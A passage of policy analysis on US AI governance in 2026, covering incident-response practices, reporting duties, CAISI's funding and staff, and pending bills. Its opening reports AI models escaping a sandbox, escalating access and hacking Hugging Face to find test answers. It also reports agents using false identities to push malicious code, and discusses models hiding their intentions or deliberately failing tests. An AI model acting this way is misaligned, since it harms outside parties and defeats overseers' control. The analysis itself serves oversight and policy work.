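In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, the models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. They found a flaw, unknown to the software's makers, in a program the environment used to fetch software packages. From there they gained wider permissions and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

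TechTarget reported that the models had inferred that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test. METR, which investigated in August, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. In both accounts, nobody had ordered the break-in. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, largely using its own AI. Its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

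The incident doesn't fit the plan's categories well. The boundary around the models failed, but no outsider had poisoned them or fed them misleading inputs, so this was not an attack on an AI system. The models had not broken down either, since they were performing a hacking task very skillfully.

British tests that month showed that this could also happen outside OpenAI's environment. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and found that they took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards,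 so the figure does not measure how often products on sale would fail. But developers test their strongest models under similar conditions, and the Hugging Face attack began under such conditions.

### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Their document's title is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, where "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the practices as progress on the plan's recommendation about incident response. NIST would probably have produced some guidance without the Hugging Face attack, because it had held its workshop two months earlier. The attack and similar disclosures by other companies that summer are the most likely reason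 that the first document deals with agents in training and testing.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the practices in five phases.

| Phase | Practices | What operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Give agents only the access they need, build ways to stop them quickly, hold drills and assess the risk before starting |
| Detect | 3–4 | Watch the model, the software around it, the computers and the network, and keep the monitors out of the agents' reach |
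| Respond | 5–6 | Save the evidence, shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords they obtained |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from clean copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8–10 | Tell the organisations affected, meet legal reporting duties, and share lessons with the government and, where appropriate, the public |

*США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, concludes that the document offers no fundamentally new methods of protection and collects existing ones in a checklist. This assessment is fair for most of the individual controls. Security teams have long restricted access, kept logs and planted "canaries", such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it reveals misuse.

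But the document has some new elements, the most important of which is its definition of a "control incident". This is an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or safeguards an operator has set to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The AI is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking, and an agent could also cause one by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm without permission. The document has a second category for near misses.

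The plan's drafters had dropped the evasion of human control from Biden's list of dangers. It reappeared less than fifteen months after the plan in the October practices, which NIST counts as progress on the plan. The practices have much less legal force than Biden's order because they impose no new duty on anyone.

The agencies also advise operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In the plan, the White House had worried about outsiders attacking a system. Under the new practices, operators should test their own monitors by attacking them, and treat a model's output as possibly containing an attack on the monitor reading it. When they use AI to check the facts of an incident, they should use models from a different family than the one under investigation, presumably because related models may share faults.

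Another new idea is "training-safe recovery". The agencies ask developers to design recovery procedures that neither reinforce a model's bad behaviour nor help to hide it. Suppose a monitor catches an agent because it wrote in its working notes that it would look for a way onto the internet. If the developer trains the model never to write such notes, the model may learn to leave them out but still look for a way onto the internet, which would make the next incident harder to detect. Safety researchers have worried about this problem for years, and it has little to do with conventional cybersecurity.

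### Where the practices stop

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should start or resume training only if their senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, which leaves the decision to the company. The agencies recommend independent auditors, but leaders of a company that is behind schedule may accept the risk too readily. Writing in the National Law Review, employees of a law firm expect courts to use the practices to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably. If they are right, a company that ignored the practices could be held liable even though it broke no rule.

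The definition also excludes cases in which an adversary gave the instruction. It is a control incident if an agent sends out a customer list because that seemed a quick way to finish its task, but not if the agent was following a hidden command in a web page. The distinction makes sense for prevention, since hidden commands call for better defences against outsiders, while an agent that takes harmful shortcuts needs to be better behaved or more tightly confined. But a responder who sees the list being sent out cannot tell which case it is, and needs to stop the agent either way.

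An executive of the security vendor Mitiga makes a different complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party, including Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belongs to the main audience of the NIST document. NIST's practices do call for developers to notify victims, even those that were not the final target. But according to the same article, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about its breach, and victims that have not been notified need their own way to detect a breach.

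Reporting to the government also depends on developers' goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the leading developers' industry body, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange to help everyone learn, from incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority. The October practices add only to information sharing. Under them, developers should meet their existing legal duties and then volunteer details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA.

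The practices also cover only part of what the White House asked for. The plan addressed critical services, such as hospitals and power companies, whose AI might fail, while the October document is mainly for the few organisations that build and test the most capable agents. NIST intends to fill the gap by updating its main incident response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part A would cover the water company's poisoned model, and Part B, if NIST writes it, would cover the hospital's scheduling model, which nobody attacked.

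## What did the plan leave out, and how serious are the gaps?

The most serious gap in the AI Action Plan is that it doesn't require developers to tell the government anything about dangerous models. President Biden's executive order had required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests, and the White House did not replace that requirement. It also dropped work on discrimination and most of the language on cooperation with other countries. Some other measures that safety advocates wanted are missing from both the plan and Biden's order.

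| Measure | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | AI Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government on large training runs and test results | Required | None |
| Discrimination by AI systems | A priority across government | NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk guide |
| Cooperation with other countries | Shared safety principles, even with competitors | Export controls and DNA screening with allies; opposition to "burdensome" rules abroad |
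| Testing before release | Not required | Not required |
| Reports of AI incidents | No general duty | No duty |
| Liability for harm | Enforcement of existing law | Review of consumer protection cases that "unduly burden AI innovation" |

### The reporting duty

Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), developers had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and what their red-team tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

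The duty's threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The order also required reports on any cluster that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

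This is a crude measure of danger, because a developer could train a specialised hacking model with much less computing. But developers can estimate the figure before training, so the government hears about a model before anyone can test it. The classified threshold in Trump's June 2026 order is based on hacking ability, which is closer to the danger itself. However, officials can apply it only once there is a model to test, and only if the developer brings them the model.

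Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act. According to Lawfare, he used Title VII, which lets the government gather information, rather than Title I, the Act's main power to compel companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, still called this overreach, arguing that the Act is confined to national defence and that earlier presidents had used it for tangible shortages and production crises. The objection has some merit, since the threshold would cover a shopping assistant as well as a military system. But asking a company what it is building is a mild use of a law that can also compel it to act. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was probably threatening Anthropic with Title I in 2026.

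After a pilot survey, the Commerce Department's export control bureau proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 (BIS, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions (Akin, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, 2024). Trump rescinded the underlying order four months after the proposal, while the duty was still being developed, so there was little time to judge whether it was useful.

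The order might have helped somewhat with the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. OpenAI would have had to tell the government that it was developing the model, how it was protecting the model and what its hacking tests had found. But the company may not have had to report the break-in, because the order had no separate duty to report incidents. Officials would have known earlier what the model could do, but they might not have learned of the attack any sooner.

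### Discrimination and cooperation abroad

Biden's order committed the government to holding AI developers and users to standards against unlawful discrimination, in areas from hiring to healthcare, but the plan has no such commitment. The drafters wanted deletions from NIST's risk guide, which indicates that this omission, unlike some of the others, was deliberate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) objected that AI bias is measurable, well documented, and can harm rural communities as well as the groups people usually have in mind. Suppose a hospital buys a heart disease detection model trained mostly on patients from large cities. If the model misses more cases among farm workers, that is a safety failure by any ordinary standard. Laws against discrimination still apply, and NIST can still measure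 a model's accuracy for different groups, but a hospital that relies on federal guidance will have less reason to ask for those figures.

The plan has reduced international cooperation less than its text suggested. Michael Depp, a researcher at CNAS, read its attack on "vague 'codes of conduct'" as mostly a change of tone, since the US had long been sceptical of binding global rules and had proposed vague codes of its own. CAISI later assessed a Chinese model jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, and American cybersecurity agencies wrote guidance on AI agents with their counterparts in four allied countries. Biden had also wanted to promote safety principles with competitors, which in practice meant China. The plan has no equivalent, and cooperation with allies cannot make up for that.

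### What neither president required

Biden's order did not require developers to test their models. Until NIST had written its guidance, developers had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run for certain dangers. Neither the order nor the plan required a developer to pass a test before releasing a model.

Neither document created a general duty to report AI incidents either. The plan prepares agencies to respond to them, but Christopher Covino, a researcher at IAPS, pointed out that it lacks a way to coordinate the response when an incident affects several industries. He suggested a federal group like the existing one for major cyberattacks. If a faulty model disrupted hospitals and power companies on the same day, for example, such a group could decide who should investigate and who should tell the public.

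A president can do little about liability alone, because Congress, state legislatures and the courts mostly decide who can sue whom. But the Biden and Trump administrations pushed in opposite directions. Biden's order promised to enforce existing consumer protection law against AI companies. The plan recommends reviewing Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden to make sure they do not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommends reviewing the commission's past settlements and orders, and seeking to change or cancel any that impose such a burden. Depending on how "unduly" is interpreted, the review could remove a pointless paperwork requirement or release a company from a promise to stop misleading its customers.

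### A system that acts against its operators

The plan never describes an American model that deceives its developers or resists correction. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a searchable copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, does not mention deception. The nearest phrase is "backdoors and other malicious behavior", in a passage about adversaries' systems.

Two passages in the plan could still cover deception by AI systems. The research programme on AI control is the better fit, because methods for keeping a model within bounds should work whether it strays by accident or by design. DARPA later made this explicit in its research agenda. But the plan gives nobody the job of checking whether today's models need those methods. The other passage is the introduction's promise to watch for unforeseen risks. No agency has that job, and deception was already a known risk in July 2025.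 Biden's order had named it, and an article from the American Enterprise Institute that month cited a growing body of research on deception and scheming by language models. The article called the plan's steps on interpretability modest given the risks.

A determined official at CAISI could still use the plan to justify testing models for deception. The plan asks CAISI to measure hacking ability, and she couldn't trust those measurements if a model might recognize the tests and deliberately fail them. But CAISI could skip the deception tests without breaching the plan's recommendations.

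The Hugging Face attack, which nobody had ordered, makes this gap look more serious than it did at the time. The government's October 2026 guidance on such incidents partly closes the gap, but only for operators that choose to follow the guidance.

### Pressure on state laws

Without federal duties, state law is the main way AI developers might face binding safety rules. Earlier in the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House took a milder approach in the plan. It wanted to withhold federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws".

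The plan tells the budget office to work with agencies to limit a state's funding if its AI rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". Read narrowly, this would only prevent waste, such as paying for an AI tool for a state's hospitals when the state bans such tools. But on a broader reading, a state could lose a grant for farm drones because it requires chatbot companies to publish their safety tests. The plan also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

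People disagreed about how much this provision mattered. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* for the Institute for Law & AI, considered it a sensible alternative to a moratorium. He could not identify any significant source of AI-related federal money for states, and he doubted that the Federal Communications Commission had the power to override many of their laws. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought the administration was using funding to seek an effect similar to the moratorium's, and he expected the result to depend on how broadly it interpreted "AI-related". Cara Labrador of IAPS worried about funding for programmes unrelated to AI. Some on the right were also uneasy. The American Enterprise Institute compared the provision to earlier federal attempts to influence states through funding, which conservatives had fought.

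Chilukuri and Labrador were closer to right. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Bullock was right that there was little AI money to withhold, but the order also sought to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

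The pressure matters for safety because states have begun to fill the gaps. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines frontier models by the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as Biden's order. A successful challenge to such a law would remove a reporting duty that has no federal equivalent.

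### Was it AI safety by another name?

The law firm Steptoe (2025) asked this question and leaned towards yes. It noted that the plan's sections on interpretability, control, testing and weapons risks would be familiar to any expert in the field. Americans for Responsible Innovation went further and compared the proposed system of evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approvals of medicines.

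That comparison shows the flaw in this reading, because a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, whereas an AI company can release a model regardless of what CAISI finds. The plan kept much of the subject matter of AI safety but left out the power for officials to block a release.

Later events support the claim about subject matter. DARPA's research agenda and the October guidance both contain ideas that safety researchers would recognise as their own. Steptoe predicted that some binding national security rules would follow, and was partly right. The DNA screening policy of November 2026 has real penalties, but they apply to laboratories, not AI developers. In June, the administration used binding powers to make Anthropic suspend two models, but this was an order to one company, not a rule that others could read and follow.

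### Did everything depend on execution?

Bullock, IAPS and the Federation of American Scientists all praised the safety sections and warned that their value would depend on what agencies did next. The Federation said the plan would remain "aspirational" without money, staff and clear timelines. The American Enterprise Institute noted that about a third of the recommended actions named no lead agency. Jenny Marron of IAPS asked whether the security provisions would get executive orders, as the parts promoting AI development had.

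This was the most accurate of the July 2025 readings, but also the least risky to make, because nearly every government plan depends on execution. Trump's June 2026 order partly answered Marron's question. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, described it as establishing a framework to strengthen the security of frontier AI. But the order was a response to Mythos, so anyone waiting for agencies to work through the plan's list would have missed the most important change.

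Some gaps would have remained even if every agency had carried out every recommendation on time. Developers would still have had no duty to report a dangerous model or an escaped agent. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, wrote that the plan contained little on transparency from American developers, whose unreleased models might be more advanced than any adversary's. He suggested legal protection for employees who report dangers.

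### Did industry get what it wanted?

GRIP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*, an article on a compliance news site, described the plan as a "green light" for the industry to move as fast as it liked. The best argument for this view is that the provisions, taken together, gave developers voluntary tests, help with security, a friendlier Federal Trade Commission and pressure on the states most likely to regulate them, but imposed no duties in return. Businesses were pleased. In endorsements collected by the American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, praised the plan for "removing roadblocks", and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, supported its measures on infrastructure and permits.

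Praise of this kind is weak evidence about the safety provisions, since a company may praise the plan for faster permits without having any opinion on interpretability. The history of the June 2026 order is stronger evidence. Defense One (2026) reported that the White House abandoned the stricter draft after industry complained of overregulation, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) called the final version "more favorable to industry".

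But ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Companies had won freedom from published rules, but the government could still act against them, and some may have preferred rules they could plan around. Developers have also asked for more government involvement than one would expect from this reading. OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI, and the heads of four leading AI companies called for mandatory DNA screening, so they did not oppose binding rules on principle, at least for another industry.

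### Would rules have been premature?

The White House argued in its defence that AI is too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It quoted Vice President Vance's warning that onerous rules would unfairly benefit established companies, which can afford lawyers that a start-up cannot. The R Street Institute made the case more constructively, seeing the building of AI infrastructure as an opportunity to develop new safeguards.

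The argument is strongest against compulsory testing. Bullock, who supported the plan's work on evaluations, said the science of measuring AI capabilities was still in its infancy. If Congress had set a pass mark in law in 2025, developers might have spent years training models to pass a bad test. This is a real concern, since CAISI's findings on how easily Chinese models could be hijacked were out of date within a year.

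The argument is much weaker against reporting requirements, because a developer does not need a mature science of measurement to tell the government that it is training a very large model or that its agents have broken into another company's systems. Officials also learn from reports what they need to write good rules later. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in 2024, Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said it would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems.

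Some people who welcomed the plan thought voluntary measures might be temporary. Janet Egan of CNAS wrote in July 2025 that mandatory security requirements for developers "may ultimately be needed". She also warned that a large AI incident could destroy public trust and stall the industry, as a few accidents had done with nuclear power. That November CNAS (2025) called the plan an ambitious foundation and argued that the government had to get better at detecting and managing AI risks without overregulating.

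The events of 2026 have weakened the argument that rules are premature. A simple duty to notify victims and the government within a few days would have required no new science, and it might have shortened Australia's 84-day wait to hear from OpenAI. The case for delaying a licensing system is still reasonable, because officials would have to decide which models are too dangerous to release, and the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how little agreement there is about that.

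## Which provisions have money, staff and law behind them?

The AI Action Plan relied on CAISI (now CAISSI) more than any other unit for safety work. CAISSI has about $10 million a year, no permanent director and no law establishing it. Some other safety provisions have firmer support, mainly those covering the armed forces' and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. The Wilson Center's audit, the best available count of the plan's progress, barely reflects these differences.

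### The one-year audit

The Wilson Center sorted the plan's 103 recommendations by the progress the public could verify as of 27 August 2026. It judged 7 complete, 54 partly carried out and 9 in progress, and could not verify the other 33. By that count, 59% had been at least partly carried out.

A recommendation counted as "complete" if it had led to a public administrative output. Most of the evidence was documents such as guidance, requests for information and calls for funding proposals, so an agency could do well by publishing one. The Wilson Center acknowledges this, and writes that the record is weaker wherever a recommendation depends on construction, money from Congress or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

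Model testing did comparatively well. The Wilson Center took CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as signs of a working evaluation programme, though it found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy software or protect infrastructure. Biosecurity did worse. The auditors found no replacement for the 2024 DNA screening framework (one arrived ten weeks later) and no data exchange between suppliers. They found partial progress on data-centre security in the first draft of NIST SP 800-239, which analyses threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations.

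The Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for a first round of data centres and offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines, but the Wilson Center could not identify a completed data centre or any power delivered. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its programme for selling American AI abroad but had not publicly named a priority package. Unlike CAISI, these programmes mostly had no finished work to show. The comparison favours CAISI, though, because a small team can test a model and write a report much faster than a power line can be built.

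A count like this gives every recommendation the same weight, so a weekend hackathon would score as much as a national rule on DNA orders. It shows whether something exists, but little about whether it works. It also goes out of date quickly. CAISI got credit in August for publishing reports, but by November it had stopped publishing its research. The count doesn't show how much the plan caused, either. For example, the Energy Department had listed 16 possible sites three months before the plan came out.

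According to the Wilson Center, when OSTP director Michael Kratsios testified to Congress in January 2026, he reduced the plan to three priorities, none of them about safety: removing barriers to innovation, energy dominance and exports of American technology.

### Money

Congress gave CAISI "up to $10 million" for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a translated Associated Press story, reports that this is about an eighth of what CAISI's British counterpart gets, which would put the British figure at roughly $80 million. Ten million dollars would pay for six of the largest projects in AI Forge, DARPA's research programme, and is about 0.5% of the money available for transmission lines.

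The government as a whole spends more than CAISI's budget on testing models, because the NSA and the Energy Department pay their own specialists. The NSA's budget is secret. But CAISI's budget matters most for work that outsiders can use, such as standards and published evaluations, because the security agencies have little reason to do it.

The National Science Foundation has put much larger sums into other parts of the plan. It is investing $380 million in a network of laboratories that scientists can run remotely, the Wilson Center reports. It is also contributing $75 million to a project to build open AI models for science, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for the hearing at which Kratsios testified.

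Trump's executive orders have added tasks but no money. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409, on models' hacking abilities, relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury's 2027 budget did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse it had to set up. The Treasury would have to pay for it with funds meant for something else. NIST is in a similar position with its new duties on DNA screening.

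Members of Congress from both parties think CAISI needs more money. A bill to establish the unit in law, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said that even the proposed increases might be too low (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). He did not try to change the figure because he did not want to delay the bill.

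Even if the bill authorised $100 million, it would not provide the money, because Congress funds agencies in two steps. An authorisation says that an agency may do certain work and suggests how much it should cost, and a separate appropriation supplies the money. Appropriators can give less than the authorised amount, or nothing. They can also fund a unit that has no authorisation, which is how CAISSI gets its $10 million now.

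### Staff

The plan recommended recruiting leading AI researchers into NIST, CAISI, the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a leading researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director. He held the post for four days. In a letter released in August by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that many people attributed his departure to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Whatever the reason, researchers at leading companies who are considering a job at CAISI now have to ask whether a dispute between their company and the White House could end it.

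His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, so his background carried no such risk. He left in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without explaining it, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Khanna's letter calls it a resignation but elsewhere cites reports that the White House forced him out, so the cause remains uncertain.

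Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who also runs NIST, then became acting director. Khanna expected to wait several more weeks for a permanent nominee. In November, Independent en Español reported that the post was still vacant and that other staff had left.

CAISI's technical work continued. It published two evaluations in July, the month Fall resigned, and its staff helped write the October practices on AI incidents. Its analysts can evidently test models without a director's guidance, but they need someone senior to defend the work when other officials want to take it over or keep it from the public. CAISI lacked such a person for most of 2026.

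Obernolte's bill would also cap how many "critical technical experts" the unit could hire. He proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, saying nobody yet knew the right number.

### Plans, orders and statutes

The July 2025 plan is advice, and an agency can ignore it unless the president objects. An executive order can tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have, but it cannot give them new ones. Any later president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. A law passed by Congress stays in force until it expires or Congress changes it, and it can impose new duties on companies.

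The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, changed its name and tasks with a press statement, and a future secretary could close it about as easily.

By contrast, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires NIST to produce its guide to managing AI risk. The plan recommends deleting parts of the guide but does not recommend abolishing it. Its drafters might have wanted to keep the guide anyway, but if not, they would have had to deal with that legal requirement.

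A statute also offers only limited protection. If Congress established CAISI in law but didn't fund it, or a president left it without a director, it might still do very little.

### Attempts to write the testing unit into law

Congress has been trying to do this since before Trump returned. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorise a similar centre, but it did not become law. On 14 January 2026 the committee's research subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan with Kratsios as its only witness. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte argued there that it was unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Kratsios agreed that making CAISI permanent was important.

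Obernolte valued CAISI's model evaluations, which he thought would give regulators in fields such as medicine and transport the tools they need. Kratsios wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards instead, because NIST is good at them and they help AI spread through industry. Under Kratsios' version, CAISI could become permanent but do less of the testing the plan assigned to it.

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft is nearly 270 pages long, and its section on CAISI comes second, after the definitions. FedScoop reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years and require large frontier developers to tell the government about critical safety incidents. It would also override state laws on how developers build AI models.

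The draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight committees would have had to consider it, so its drafters split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The part on CAISI became the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans. The committee passed it a week later by 29 votes to 0 (Office of Congresswoman Foushee, 2026).

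The bill, as put to the House Science Committee, would rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give the commerce secretary 60 days after enactment to establish it. A draft from two days before the bill's introduction covers protection against jailbreaks, tampering, leaked data and hidden instructions (House Science Committee, 2026). The bill would make the center permanent, but testing would still depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

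According to the House Science Committee, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, won a voice vote during the committee's debate to add the task of assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. METR had asked the White House in 2025 to test for this ability, but the plan did not include it in its list.

Other members of Congress have written their own versions. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, defines the centre's purpose as evaluating the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems. This would bring back the word "safety", which Lutnick had removed from the unit's name. A Senate bill, S. 3952, pairs the centre with testbeds.

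Two more bills would impose duties on developers, which the plan did not do. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with the heaviest requirements for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before deploying them.

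According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to review a model for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy it anyway. That protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed NSA didn't finish its review in time.

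| Measure | What it does or would do | New duties for AI developers? | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Puts the testing unit into law, with $20 million a year authorised | No | Through committee, awaiting a House vote |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Risk plans, audits and incident reports | Yes | Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before deployment | Yes | Referred to two House committees |
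| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | Testing standards for AI in defence and intelligence | No general duty | Law |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 | Renewal of protections for sharing cyber-threat information, among much else | No general duty | Passed the House; final text unsettled |

These bills also differ on who should do the testing. Obernolte's would strengthen the civilian unit, while Gottheimer's would give the decisive role to the NSA, as Trump did in June. If Congress passed both, a developer might face a voluntary test by one agency and a compulsory test by another for much the same dangers.

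### Why a unanimous bill has stalled

By mid-September, none of the pieces of the Great American AI Act that had cleared committee had reached the House floor, including one that had passed its committee 29 to 0. Saxena reported that Obernolte told a broadband industry conference the process was "frustratingly slow" and that the pieces could be recombined into one bill for a vote in December.

Recombining them would bring back the override of state laws, which has drawn more opposition than any other part. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and Trahan's office said it would apply to frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Few members object to CAISSI itself, but many may oppose a package that also overrides state laws.

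The November elections made this harder. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports these results and says that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require audits when a company uses AI to build new AI with little human involvement. In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), but Democrats have little reason to accept his terms when they expect a majority within weeks.

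They will not be able to legislate alone next year either, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for legislation on topics that interest both parties, including the safety of frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

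Congress has moved faster on energy permits than on CAISI. Senators introduced a bill to speed up permits for energy projects in September, and the House sent it to Trump on 1 December, according to *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), an article in Common Dreams, a left-wing news site that opposed the bill. If he signs it, the plan's goal of more power for data centres will have a law behind it about three months after the bill was introduced. The CAISI bill had been pending for more than five months.

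### What is already law

The plan's safety work has its firmest legal support in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1533 requires the defence secretary to set up a team to assess AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The team must write a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and a check that systems comply with the department's ethical principles for AI.

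The act also covers the intelligence agencies. Lawfare reports that they must set testing standards for common uses of AI, with stricter standards for riskier uses, and track their systems' "safety, fairness, transparency, accountability" and other qualities. This language resembles the Biden administration's. The plan only recommended a standard on AI assurance for these agencies, but the act legally requires them to do something close to it.

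These sections cover only the Defense Department's use of AI. If the department wants to use a model to plan supply routes, its staff will have to test the model under the new framework, but the sections don't require anyone to test the same model before its developer sells it to the public.

Congress had not finished the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 by the start of December. The House had passed its version, but the Senate had failed in July to begin debate, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version would extend to 2035 a law, due to expire on 11 December, that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Without that law, the plan's proposed centre for sharing warnings about attacks on AI would be much less useful, because a power company's lawyers, for example,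 might advise it not to share information. In November, though, the fight over AI in the defence bill was mostly about chip sales to China.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The newest backing for safety work comes from the White House and is not binding. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The executives also promised to meet regularly to agree on good practice, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

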